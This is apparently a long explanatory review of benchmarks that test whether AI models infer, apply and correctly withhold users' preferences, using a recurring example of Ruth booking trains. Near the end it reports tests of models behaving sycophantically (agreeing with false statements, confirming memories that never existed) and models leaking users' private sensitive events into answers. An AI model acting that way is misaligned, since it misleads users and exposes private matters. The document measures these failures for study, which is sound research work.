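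Twenty years of vaccination records wouldn't help a model predict this. A record of Daniel skipping the vaccination one autumn when his daughter was away would help a lot, as would a remark to the pharmacist about the baby. Both of them keep their goals when the tablets arrive, and only the means change. This seems to be common. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research showing that people often keep a goal while switching between ways of reaching it. So a model that learns the goal should generalize better than one that learns the habit, provided the history contains enough information to identify the goal.

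*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports that a Bayesian model, which weighs possible explanations by how well they account for the data, could recover in fine detail the values behind people's choices in economic games. These games measure how much people care about others' payoffs. An experimenter can design them so that different motives lead to different choices, but Ruth's travel history wasn't designed to distinguish her motives.

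### Test items that separate rival explanations

Asking whether Daniel will get vaccinated next autumn would be a poor test of whether a model understands him, because every explanation of his history leads to the same answer. The tablets are a better test because the explanations lead to different answers. In general, a tester should list the plausible explanations of a user's history, work out what each one predicts for a new case, and choose cases where the predictions differ.

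Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test this way in *Deep Value Benchmark*. In their opening example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant might learn that the patient wants thorough explanations, or that the patient wants family doctors. To find out which, we can offer a choice between a specialist who explains things well and a family doctor who doesn't.

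Each simulated user in the benchmark prefers options that combine a deep value, such as avoiding harm, with a shallow feature, such as formal language. The rejected options combine a different value with the opposite feature. The model is given 5 to 40 of these choices. It then has to predict the user's choice between two options with the features swapped, so that the preferred value now comes with informal language.

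Nine models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4.1, followed the deep value only 30% of the time on average, and all nine scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Showing them more choices made almost no difference, which makes sense because each additional choice supported both explanations equally. These models are old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

The models' predictions are also hard to call wrong, because the history was designed to fit "this user cares about avoiding harm" and "this user likes formal language" equally well. Someone who thinks the first explanation is more likely must be assuming that values generally matter more than style. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the choice that matches the value isn't always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores. The 30% is better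 read as a measure of which explanation the models lean towards than as an error rate.

In a follow-up experiment, Ashkinaze and colleagues explicitly told the models to generalize the deep value, but the average rose only to 33%. This is stronger evidence of a weakness in the models, because the instruction removed the ambiguity about what to do. The models did well when told which values the options embodied, so their difficulty seems to be working out which value is behind a set of choices.

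The tester could give the original items a right answer by adding a few choices to the history where the value and the feature favor different options. If the patient once picked a talkative dermatologist over a hurried family doctor, a preference for family doctors becomes a much worse explanation of the patient's choices. The model would then have to identify this one choice among forty others and use it.

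Rejected options can also show which preference explains someone's choices. The cheap trains Ruth took all left before eight in the morning, so she might like low fares or early starts. If she also turned down expensive trains that left before eight, early starts can't explain why she preferred the cheap ones. A tester who keeps only the records of tickets she bought loses this evidence.

### Preferences that people construct on the spot

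All of this assumes that Ruth has a preference about the Vienna trains for the model to predict. Much psychological research suggests that she may not have one until somebody asks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and applies it to the ratings that developers use to train language models. It cites Paul Slovic's finding that people often form a preference when they have to choose, using whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher rating. They also react differently to the same treatment when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate.

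Ruth could easily behave like this. She might say no when the assistant asks whether she wants to spend an extra €86, and also say no when it asks whether she wants her father to change trains twice. It is unclear which answer is right.

Kanwal and Tran take the objection further and argue that asking about a preference helps form it. Making a choice can also change what people want afterwards, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that changing only the wording of the question could meaningfully shift the preferences people stated, although the effect varied between settings. If asking does help form preferences, the test may create the answer it is supposed to check.

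The problem is large enough to affect real datasets. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their analysis, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A tester therefore can't take every recorded answer as a fact about what someone wants. The flipped verdicts weren't necessarily meaningless, since removing any group of people can change a close vote. Judging harm in the abstract is also probably harder than choosing a train.

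The best reply is that a preference can be constructed only when someone considers the question and still be predictable. Nobody knows the total of a restaurant bill until someone adds it up, but the total doesn't depend on who adds it. Ruth may never have thought about Vienna, but when she does, she will base her answer on things that were already true of her, such as her savings and her worry about her father. De Font-Reaulx's definition allows for this, because it concerns how she would judge an outcome if she encountered it.

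The reply works only when different ways of asking lead to the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs that a preference is genuine: it stays the same over time, stays the same when the wording changes, predicts what the person does, and fits with their related attitudes. They treat these as matters of degree. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a model can reasonably learn that. But if the choice depends on which option comes first, a model can learn little about the person from it.

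A LessWrong post, *value generalisation 2 the missing hole in ais abilities*, makes the broader claim that values, unlike predictions about the physical world, have no ground truth to test against. That may be true of what an AI ought to value. It is less convincing for a personalized model, because a tester can find out what Ruth would choose and whether she would choose it again if the question were worded differently.

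### Which test items have a right answer

One reason a test item may have no right answer is that Ruth has no settled preference, in which case no amount of data about her would help. A tester can check for this by asking her the question in at least two ways, one starting with the price and one with her father, and dropping the item if her answers conflict.

Or Ruth may have a clear preference that her history doesn't reveal. A tester can still record her answer, but a model could match it only by luck or by relying on what most people would want. These items shouldn't count towards a score for inferring preferences from her history, but they can be used to check whether a model indicates uncertainty when that history doesn't settle the answer.

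That leaves items where Ruth's answer is stable and her history, combined with ordinary knowledge about people, rules out the plausible explanations that would lead to a different choice. An item worth including should also be one where at least one simple rule that fits most of her history, such as "take the cheapest," gives the wrong answer. Deciding which explanations are plausible takes judgment, since no tester can list them all. One safeguard is to write the list before seeing any model's answers.

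The tester also has to decide how to handle false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they only want to because they wrongly think it is harmless, and he leaves the question open. Suppose Ruth wants the cheap train because she wrongly thinks both stations have lifts. The tester could reasonably ask the model to predict either her choice today or her choice after she learns about the stairs, but has to specify which.

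By these standards, the Vienna trip isn't yet a fair test item. Ruth probably has a stable preference, or will once she has looked at the trains, but we can't infer it from eleven cheap tickets she bought for herself alone. The trip would become a good test item if her history also showed that she once paid €90 for a taxi to spare her aunt a change of trains.

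## Recalling a stated preference and inferring an unstated one

Once Ruth's history includes the €90 taxi for her aunt, an assistant could infer that she will probably want the direct train to Vienna. If she had instead written, "When I'm with my father, always book direct," the assistant would only have to find and apply that sentence. Either way it would recommend the same ticket, so a tester can't tell from the recommendation alone whether the assistant inferred the preference or recalled it, and has to control what the history contains.

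### How far the evidence lies from the preference

Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE-BENCH*, distinguish three cases:

- The history states the preference. Ruth has said that she is vegetarian, and now she wants a restaurant in Vienna.
- The history contains related evidence. Ruth once paid for a taxi to spare her aunt a change of trains, and the assistant infers that she would pay to spare her father two.
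- The evidence lies in a different concept space. Suppose Ruth has only ever talked to the assistant about her work, and her messages show that she checks every invoice twice. The assistant has to guess how much time she wants between trains.

A concept space is a set of ideas about one subject, such as personality traits or ways of coping with distress. A message about invoices doesn't resemble a preference about connections, so searching the history for similar text won't help. The assistant needs a link from outside the history, for instance that careful people like to have time to spare. Jiang and colleagues write the whole process as

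$$p_0 \to p_* \xrightarrow{\phi} r_0 \to r_*$$

$p_0$ is the evidence in the history, and $p_*$ is what the model infers from it, such as "Ruth is careful." The link $\phi$ turns $p_*$ into a first guess at her preference, $r_0$, such as "she wants time to spare." The model then adapts this guess to the current request to get $r_*$, such as a 25-minute connection instead of an 8-minute one.

The taxi example also needs some outside knowledge, such as that changing trains is hard after a hip operation, so there is no sharp line between related evidence and evidence from another concept space. To check that their own test items clearly relied on the second kind, Jiang and colleagues compared every message in a user's history with both the question and the reference answer. Even the closest messages generally had a similarity near zero.

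### Preferences that users express and preferences that follow from them

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealPref, a benchmark that covers the first two cases. For each of 100 invented users, GPT-4.1 wrote a life history, ten preferences that come up in conversation, and three more that never come up but follow from the ten. Each of the 1,300 preferences has its own test question.

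For every preference that comes up, GPT-4.1 wrote four versions of the conversation. One user finds gym routines monotonous and would rather dance at community events. She reveals this in four ways:

1. She says so outright in her first message.
2. She asks for cheap weekend activities and mentions it explicitly later in the conversation.
3. She hints at it, saying that she has never understood how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every day.
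4. She reveals it over several conversations. First she asks for help sticking to a gym routine. Later she reports that she joined a flash mob and had more fun than at any gym session.

Guo and colleagues mixed these conversations with unrelated ones, up to a total of about 247,000 tokens (pieces of words), and tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. For open-ended questions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on whether it showed awareness of the preference, fitted the preference, and was useful. On a sample of 100 answers, its scores correlated well with a human judge's, at 0.85 to 0.89.

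GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did worse as the users became less explicit. The differences were statistically significant on all three scales, except between hints and gradual revelation. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B showed no consistent significant decline. Guo and colleagues suggest that the weaker models may not have been using the preferences much in the first place.

Hints are not especially hard to understand. When Guo and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only the relevant conversation and a multiple-choice question, the model answered correctly 97% of the time for hints and 96% for gradual revelation, compared with 98% and 96% for people. Models seem to have more trouble finding the clues among thousands of words about other things, and using them without being reminded. GPT-5's scores also fell when the unrelated conversations came after the clues instead of between them, even at the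 same total length.

A small experiment with memory software supports the same conclusion. Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B either the five past exchanges most similar to the question or notes from Mem0, a program that extracts facts from conversations and stores them. With the past exchanges, the average awareness score fell from 4.45 when users stated information directly to 3.70 when they revealed it gradually. With Mem0, it fell only from 4.48 to 4.29, probably because Mem0 could combine the clues before the question was asked.

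### What a reminder can fix

To test the three preferences that users never express, Guo and colleagues gave the models a history that gradually revealed each of the other ten. The models scored lower on questions about these three than on questions about the ten. Adding a sentence before the question that instructed the model to recall the user's preferences and follow them raised the scores. Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B did better on the unexpressed preferences with this reminder than on the expressed ones without it. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved, but stayed below their earlier scores on expressed preferences.

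The reminder contains no information about the user, so it can't supply a missing inference. Much of the three weaker models' problem was therefore that they answered without considering the history at all. The gap that remained for GPT-5 is better evidence that inference itself is hard, and it is probably an underestimate because the reminder also improved GPT-5's answers about expressed preferences. Some of the improvement on the awareness scale may be superficial, because a reminder encourages the model to explain itself, and an answer that never mentions or reflects the preference gets the lowest score even if its advice suits the user.

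Older results show how large this effect can be when no inference is needed. The leaderboard for *PrefEval Benchmark* covers restaurant questions from users who have stated their preferences outright. After ten turns of conversation, GPT-4o followed the preference 7% of the time without a reminder and 98% of the time with one. After 300 turns, the reminder raised GPT-4o's score only from 5% to 23%, but it raised the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from 14% to 98%. A model can therefore score low on a personalization benchmark because it doesn't apply a preference it can recall.

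*HorizonBench* (2026) separates these failures more cleanly and uses much newer models. Its simulated users talk to an assistant for six months. During that time, a life event changes one of their preferences, and they mention the event but not the new preference. To make the changes realistic, the benchmark bases how often and how much life events change preferences on 83,024 ratings collected from 160 people over 13 weeks.

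Two of the newest models did no better with only the relevant conversations than with the full history, so having to search wasn't what limited their accuracy. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. Retrieval and memory methods didn't recover the lost accuracy.

Any tester can copy this design by asking the same question under three conditions. For Ruth, these would be a full year of messages, the taxi conversation alone, and the taxi conversation with a sentence saying that she pays extra to spare frail relatives a change. The improvement from removing irrelevant conversations measures how much having to search for the relevant one hurts the model's performance. The further improvement from stating the preference measures how much having to infer it hurts performance. Any remaining errors come from failing to apply a preference the model has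 just read.

*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) applies a similar idea to assistants that operate other software. The assistant has to fill in arguments, the settings a program needs to carry out a request. In 29.3% of the test cases, the user has shown a preference across several functions without stating it, and the model must apply it to an argument that appears nowhere in the history. For example, if Ruth had chosen cheap trains and hotels, the assistant would have to set the cabin class for her first flight.

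### The odd option out

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but the options can reveal the answer. In RealPref, the user who dislikes gym routines asks how to stay active in her free time. The options are community dance events, group classes at a gym several nights a week, a structured home workout and a weightlifting schedule. The last three are all routines, so a model that knows nothing about her can still guess that the dance events are the answer.

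Guo and colleagues attribute this mainly to preferences that are dislikes. If a user hates something, the three wrong options all have to be examples of it, so they resemble one another. But the right option can also stand out when the preference is a like, as with a user in their data who prefers traditional accommodation and is going to Japan. Her options are a traditional inn with hot-spring baths, a sleek high-tech hotel, a capsule hotel and a modern Western-style hotel. Only the inn is traditional, and many guidebooks would recommend it to anybody.

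A blind test asks the same questions without the user's history to measure how much the options reveal about the correct answer. On RealPref's multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 56.3% right without the history, against 25% for random guessing. Guo and colleagues also turned each question into a true-or-false version, which presents one option and asks whether it would suit the user. The same model got 54.6% of these right without the history, against 50% for guessing.

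The two formats have different guessing rates, so we need to put them on the same scale. Suppose a model can work out a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, with a probability $g$ of guessing correctly. Its accuracy is $a = k + (1 - k)g$, which gives

$$k = \frac{a - g}{1 - g}$$

For multiple choice, $k$ is (0.563 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 42%. For true-or-false, it is (0.546 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 9%. Both formats use the same questions and options, so most of the difference must come from being able to compare the options.

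A multiple-choice score of 80% on such a test would therefore be much less impressive than it looks, because a small model could get 56% without any information about the user. The right baseline is this blind score, preferably from the same model, since a stronger model may be better at spotting the odd option. On a subset of the true-or-false questions, GPT-5 mini scored 81.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 67.9% with the user's history. If their blind scores are close to Gemini's, both made real use of the history.

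A tester can also remove the shortcut from multiple-choice questions by writing four options that each suit a different user, then asking the question once for each user. A model without the histories has no information that distinguishes the users. Whichever option it favors is right for only one of the four, so its expected score is exactly 25%. For the Vienna trip, the options could be the cheapest train, the direct train, the earliest arrival and the night train. The hard part is inventing four believable users whose histories each point to a different train.

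Open-ended questions avoid the problem because there are no options to compare. Guo and colleagues recommend them as the main task because they also distinguished the tested models better. But a language model has to score the answers, and it can give a high score to an answer that is good in general but doesn't reflect the user's preference.

### When the link is missing from the history

VIBE-Bench tests whether models can carry a user's preferences from one concept space to another. It has two tasks and 3,504 invented users, each with two to four past conversations about their work and hobbies.

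In the emotion-regulation task, the user describes something distressing and the model has to write advice. It must first work out the user's most prominent personality trait from the conversations, using the Big Five, a standard set of five personality dimensions. The trait narrows down the suitable coping strategies, such as asking friends for support, solving the problem directly or seeing the event in a different light. The model then has to base its advice on the strategy that fits the event.

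In the vocational task, the model decides whether a user's hobbies match their job. It has to identify the job, work out which of six broad types of interest the job belongs to, and compare that type with the user's hobbies. For example, if a nurse teaches adults to read at weekends, the hobby probably matches the job, because nursing and teaching both involve helping people. Half of the users have hobbies that match their job.

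Jiang and colleagues held out 32 of the 876 occupations, with 128 users, for testing, so the vocational task requires the model to classify jobs it wasn't trained on. Holding out occupations makes much less difference to the emotion-regulation task, because the links between traits and strategies are the same in training and testing, and the data from the 2,532 training users already contains many examples of them.

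Even so, the fine-tuned models chose the intended strategy for only 18% of the test users. Models that had no access to the history averaged 21%, and the best method, which added a written summary of the user to the prompt, reached 24%. The conversations contained the necessary evidence, since two fine-tuned models identified the personality trait more than 96% of the time in a separate check.

The same fine-tuned models were by far the best at imitating the reference answers. They scored 9.1 on BLEU, a measure based on shared sequences of words, while models without the history scored 3.1. The fine-tuned models had learned how the advice should sound but not which advice to give each user, so comparing their text only with the reference answers would have made fine-tuning look successful.

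Fine-tuning didn't seem to help the models choose a strategy, but the averages don't quite show that it made their choices worse, because the fine-tuned models were mostly smaller than the prompted ones. Of the two models tested both ways, Qwen3-14B went from 21.9% with prompting to 17.2% with fine-tuning, a difference of six users out of 128, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 20.3% to 19.5%, a difference of one user.

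To find out which step was failing, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on versions of the data with some of the steps already done. The table gives the accuracy of both models, as a range where they differed.

| What the model had to work with | Emotion-regulation task | Vocational task |
|---|---|---|
| The preference, stated outright | 100% | 100% |
| Information one step away from the preference | 100% | 100% |
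| Only the conversations | 18–19% | 84–86% |
| The trait or job supplied | 21–22% | 87–88% |
| The final step removed | 45–58% | 85–89% |
| Both of these changes | 57–68% | 91–95% |

The models scored perfectly when the history stated the preference or came within one step of it. When they had to cross between concept spaces, their accuracy on the emotion-regulation task fell to about 18%. A benchmark made up only of the easier items would have missed this drop. Telling the models the user's personality raised accuracy by only about three points, so inferring personality from the conversations wasn't the main obstacle.

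Jiang and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the link between concept spaces. The clearest evidence is in the bottom row, where the models had almost nothing left to learn except the link and still got 32% to 43% of the cases wrong. But removing the final step of fitting the strategy to the event also raised accuracy by 27 to 40 points. Much of the difficulty seems to come from doing both steps together.

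The models could use the link when their training examples spelled it out. Jiang and colleagues added reasoning to these examples, naming the user's trait and the strategies that go with it before giving the answer. This raised accuracy by 44 points on the emotion-regulation task and 8 on the vocational task. The fine-tuned models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants, so larger models might infer the links without being shown them.

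### Whether a high score rewards stereotyping

Jiang and colleagues took the right coping strategy for each user from a table they designed, based on psychological research into which strategies go with which traits. The users never said which strategy they wanted. For users high in neuroticism, the tendency to feel strong and lasting negative emotions, the table allows only avoidance and suppression (pushing unwanted thoughts away). The benchmark therefore has no anxious users who would rather talk to a friend, and it scores that recommendation as wrong for all of them.

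The counts in the table show what a model could score using stereotypes alone. The intended strategy is social support for 883 of the 3,504 users, so a model that recommended social support to everyone would score about 25% if the test users are typical. That is slightly better than the average for any method that Jiang and colleagues tried. A model could also ignore the distressing event, identify each user's trait, and always give the most common strategy for that trait. This would take only five fixed rules and would be right for 1,809 users, or 52%.

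The research also may not give the right answers, because it describes what people with a given trait tend to do when they are upset, which may differ from what they want an assistant to recommend. Someone who habitually avoids difficult conversations may be asking for help because they want to stop. When GPT-5-mini inferred the links between traits and strategies from the benchmark's own examples, its links differed markedly from those in the table, so the intended answers are far from obvious.

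Jiang and colleagues anticipate much of this objection. They write that the links describe tendencies in a population, not facts about any individual. They say an assistant should treat the links as weak starting assumptions for users who haven't stated a preference or provided related evidence, and should never let them override what a user says. They warn that applying the links too broadly could lead to stereotyped or overconfident personalization, and prohibit using the dataset for real emotional or career guidance.

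This is a reasonable account of how an assistant should use such links, just as a new doctor who knows only a patient's age starts from what is common at that age. But the scoring doesn't match it. A model gets full credit for the table's answer and none for any other, so it loses no points by treating the link as certain. To test whether a model treats the link as a weak assumption, the benchmark would need some users who depart from their type and whose histories show it. For example, an anxious user might mention that calling her sister always helps. The model should then recommend calling her sister, and recommending avoidance would suggest that it had only learned the stereotype.

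The objection is weaker for the vocational task, where the answer depends on the job and hobbies in the user's history. When Jiang and colleagues gave each user somebody else's history and retrained two models, the models' accuracy fell from 81% and 85% to about 50%, so they hadn't been relying on quirks of the generated text. Jiang and colleagues didn't report the same check for the emotion-regulation task. However, the vocational task doesn't involve a preference. Knowing whether a nurse's hobbies match her job according to a theory of careers is little help in predicting what she would want from an assistant.

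RealPref also has no real person's answers to its questions about inferred preferences, because GPT-4.1 wrote those preferences. In one example, a user seeks out street food and fusion cuisine, stays in quirky boutique hotels and experiments with unusual makeup. GPT-4.1 inferred that she wants originality and therefore prefers independent films to blockbusters.

Guo and colleagues' instructions ruled out stereotypes and inferences between unrelated areas, such as assuming that someone who likes spicy food has an aggressive personality. Human checkers also looked at a user's original preferences and chose the option that seemed to fit, without knowing what GPT-4.1 had decided. Only the preferences that passed this check stayed in the benchmark.

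Stereotyping is a smaller problem in RealPref than in VIBE-Bench, because each prediction is based on several of the user's own preferences instead of a personality type. But the manual check only shows that people make the same guess as GPT-4.1. Plenty of people who love boutique hotels also love blockbusters, and RealPref would mark a model wrong for correctly predicting that a user is one of them. Similarly, Ruth might pay €90 for her aunt's taxi but book her father on the train with two changes, perhaps because he insists on paying his own way and hates to waste money.

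## Preferences that hold in one context and not in another

Suppose Ruth usually wants the cheapest train, but tells a tester that she wanted the direct one to Vienna with her father. A week later she has to go to Linz alone, for the first time, and wants the cheapest train again. An assistant can make two mistakes with her preference for cheap tickets. It can fail to extend the preference to the Linz trip, or it can over-personalize by extending it to the Vienna trip.

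A fair test needs both trips, because a flawed assistant could score 100% on a test with only one kind. An assistant that always picks the cheapest train gets Linz right but Vienna wrong, and one that ignores Ruth's history and recommends direct trains to everybody does the reverse. Many personalization benchmarks include only one kind of case. In RealPref, for example, every question calls for the preference it tests, so a model can't lose points by applying preferences too widely.

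### Applying and withholding preferences in formal messages

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured both mistakes. A model writes a message on a user's behalf, such as a letter to a tax official about a discrepancy. Each of the ten invented users has a stored memory of about 152 entries, five of which are preferences about how the model should write: a role, a style, a tone, markers such as emojis, and a nickname. Bold text may suit the tax letter, but jokes don't. Testing each user's five preferences across 39 combinations of recipient and task gives 1,950 cases.

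For each case, $g = 1$ if the preference belongs in the message and $g = 0$ if it doesn't. A language-model judge then reads the message and records $z = 1$ if it reflects the preference and $z = 0$ if not. If $N$ counts the cases that meet a condition, the appropriate application rate (AAR) and the misapplication rate (MR) are

$$\text{AAR} = \frac{N(g = 1,\ z = 1)}{N(g = 1)} \qquad \text{MR} = \frac{N(g = 0,\ z = 1)}{N(g = 0)}$$

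A perfect model would have an AAR of 100% and an MR of 0%. A model that applied every preference everywhere would score 100% on both.

| Model | AAR | MR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.9% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.4% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% |
| K-EXAONE-236B | 86.1% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 82.9% | 84.6% |
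| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.8% | 58.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 38.5% |

All ten models could list every preference when asked, so memory did not cause the failures. In one failure, a model explained a user's rental history to a screening company in the voice of a comedian. In another, a different model signed a message to an insurance agent "Rambo."

A single accuracy figure would be misleading here because about 66% of the cases call for leaving the preference out, so a model that always ignored the user's preferences would be right about 66% of the time. GPT-5.2's two rates work out to about 69% accuracy overall, and the other nine models were all less accurate than a model that ignored the preferences would be.

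Yoon and colleagues report that models which apply preferences more often where they fit (AAR) also misapply them more often (MR). They conclude that models become more or less likely to apply preferences in general, instead of selecting the ones that fit. The comparison between models is weak evidence for this. The correlation between the two rates is about 0.49, and it falls to about 0.07 without Mistral 7B. The top five models differ by less than two points in AAR but by 45 points in MR.

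Comparisons within one model are more convincing. When Yoon and colleagues switched on reasoning in two model families, both rates rose. They also tried a prompt telling models to leave out preferences that didn't suit the task, and Gemini 3 Pro's MR fell from 86% to 13% while its AAR fell only from 89% to 85%. So that model could distinguish preferences that suited the task from those that didn't quite well, but mostly didn't do so until prompted.

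### The same request in two situations

In BenchPreS, the recipient and the task change together, so two messages can differ in many ways. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) changes only the situation. In one pair, the user needs food to be mouth-numbingly spicy and asks what to order at a noodle place. In the first situation, nobody else is eating from the user's bowl, and in the second, the person sharing it has been hiccuping after trying the table sauce. The benchmark has 1,227 such pairs, covering 45 preferences. The situations vary in details such as who else is there, who the recommendation is for, and how much time or money the user has.

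In the selection track, the model chooses from the same four replies in both situations. One follows the preference fully, one departs from it and acknowledges this, one departs from it without comment, and one answers an unrelated question. The model gets the pair right if it picks the first reply in the situation where the preference fits and either the second or the third in the situation where it doesn't.

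In the free-writing track, the model writes its own answers, and a language-model judge checks them. A pair of answers succeeds only if the first uses the preference, the second doesn't rely on it even implicitly, and both suit their situations. Lu and colleagues exclude pairs in which the model hedged by offering one option for each situation, leaving 1,011 to 1,153 pairs per model.

| Model | Selection: preference chosen where it fits | Selection: preference chosen where it doesn't | Selection: both right | Writing: preference used in both | Writing: both right |
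|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0% | 18.3% | 59.5% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.1% | 18.4% | 58.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4% | 23.0% | 55.2% | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6% | 20.3% | 54.1% | 81.2% | 12.7% |
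| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Scoring the pair jointly is stricter than scoring each situation separately, because one mistake is enough to lose the whole pair. Let $p$ be the share of right choices where the preference fits, and $q$ the share where it doesn't. Then

$$P(\text{both right}) = p + q - 1 + P(\text{both wrong})$$

A model that always follows the preference has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so it averages 50% over single situations but gets no pairs right. A model that flips a coin also averages 50%, but it gets 25% of pairs right. Claude Opus 5 has $p = 0.764$ and $q = 0.885$, if we count any reply that avoids the preference as right for $q$. It averages about 82% over single situations but gets only 66.4% of pairs right. This is close to the formula's minimum of 64.9%, because models rarely get both situations in a pair wrong, which would require using the preference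 only where it doesn't belong.

The wording of the situations and replies also raises the selection scores. When Lu and colleagues removed the stored memories, five models still picked the preference-following reply in 30% to 40% of the situations where it fitted and in 2% to 3% of the others. The gap was 28 to 37 points, compared with 54 to 58 points when the same models had the memories.

Models did far worse in free writing. Even in pairs where a model had chosen both replies correctly, its own answers used the preference in both situations 72% to 92% of the time. The two tracks aren't directly comparable, since even implicit reliance on the preference counts against a written answer, and no human checked the judge's verdicts on those answers. In situations where the preference didn't fit, six models' average scores for using it were between 65 and 84 out of 100 with the memories and between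 7 and 16 without them, so the judge wasn't simply seeing preferences everywhere.

A stricter prompt helped less than it had with formal messages. It cut Claude Opus 5's wrong use of preferences in the selection track from 11.5% to 3.6%, but also cut its correct use from 76.4% to 67.6%. With the same prompt, GPT-6 Astra got both written answers right in 26.8% of pairs, up from 17.9%.

### Deciding whether a preference applies, and then writing

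When a model chooses the right reply but then writes the wrong one, the error must occur somewhere between judging the situation and finishing the answer. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, looked for the step where this happens. They tested four open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters on BenchPreS and two versions of another benchmark, RPEval.

The researchers first asked the models only to label each preference "apply" or "suppress." Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 99% of the BenchPreS preferences that it should suppress. They then asked the models only to write the message. A judge rated how strongly Gemma's messages reflected those same preferences from 1 to 10, and the average rating was 9.44.

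One possible explanation is that the model loses the information about which preferences apply once it has to write. To check this, Jang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The classifiers could still recover the right labels while the models were processing a request to write, so the activations still contained that information.

Next, they had the models write the labels and then the message in a single response. A model could now fail by choosing the wrong label and following it, or by choosing the right label and then ignoring it. Wrong labels were the more common failure in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Having to write the message also made some labels much less accurate. The share of preferences Ministral-3-8B correctly labelled, among those it should suppress in BenchPreS, fell from 84% to 19%.

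To find out why, they measured how far each model leaned towards "apply" at the moment of choosing a label:

$$s = \log P(\text{apply}) - \log P(\text{suppress})$$

If the model could no longer tell the two kinds of preference apart, their scores would overlap more, whereas all the scores would rise together if it had only become more likely to apply preferences. Jang and colleagues compared three prompts that differed only in what came after the labels: nothing, a fixed sentence to copy, or a personalized answer to write. The fixed sentence raised the scores only slightly and in many cases lowered them. Asking for a personalized answer raised Ministral-3-8B's scores on BenchPreS by an average of 3.0, which multiplies the odds of "apply" by about 20. In nearly every combination, the models' ability to rank the preferences correctly did not change by more than measurement noise.

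A bias of this kind is easy to correct. Subtracting a fixed number from Ministral-3-8B's scores raised its share of correct "suppress" labels on BenchPreS from 15% to 71%. Having the model choose the labels in a separate call, then passing them back when asking for the message, also works. With this method, Gemma's leakage score on BenchPreS was only 1.06, and its score for following the preferences that did belong stayed at about 8.2. The gains were smaller on RPEval, where Gemma's leakage scores stayed around 5.

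The title is slightly too strong for Gemma. When Gemma wrote its labels before writing the message, it still got 90% of the "suppress" labels in BenchPreS right, and its leakage score fell from 9.44 to 1.83. Wrong labels therefore can't explain most of the original leakage. Gemma seems to have leaked preferences mainly when it didn't have to state a decision before writing.

### Over-personalization that these tests miss

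Some over-personalization is only noticeable across many answers. Suppose an assistant knows that Ruth likes hiking and mentions it in its advice about a birthday present, a podcast and her sore back. Each answer might be reasonable on its own, but by the third she would probably be tired of hearing about hiking. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) test for this by asking a model related but different questions and measuring how similar its answers are. The repetition score is 1 minus the average similarity between the answers' embeddings.

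Of the benchmark's 1,700 questions, 882 test for repetition, and the rest test for irrelevance and sycophancy. Some irrelevance questions are bait, meaning they resemble one of the user's interests but aren't about it. The sycophancy questions test whether the model agrees with a false statement, confirms a memory that never existed, or takes the user's side in a moral dispute.

On OP-Bench, adding a memory system lowered models' average scores by 26% to 61%. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. The benchmark is also one-sided, because it doesn't test whether models use preferences when they should, and models with no memory scored best. Hu and colleagues separately tested how well the memory systems recalled facts, but that doesn't measure whether they use a preference where it belongs.

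*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds cases where the information is true and perhaps relevant, but mentioning it would be tactless. Its 200 simulated users, based on more than a million social media interactions, include people going through a divorce, a bereavement or an illness. The model has to help them with something else without mentioning the event. Other questions test whether the model respects a user's request to avoid a subject.

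How a model receives the user's history can greatly affect the results. Gemini 3.5 Flash leaked private information in 36.6% of its answers to the sensitive-event questions when its prompt contained the whole history, but in only 6.5% when the prompt contained a summary it had written. GPT-5.5 gained nothing from a summary, so a tester can't assume that a result with one memory design will hold for another. Repetition was a smaller problem in these newer models, which scored between 80% and 98% on avoiding it in chatbot answers.

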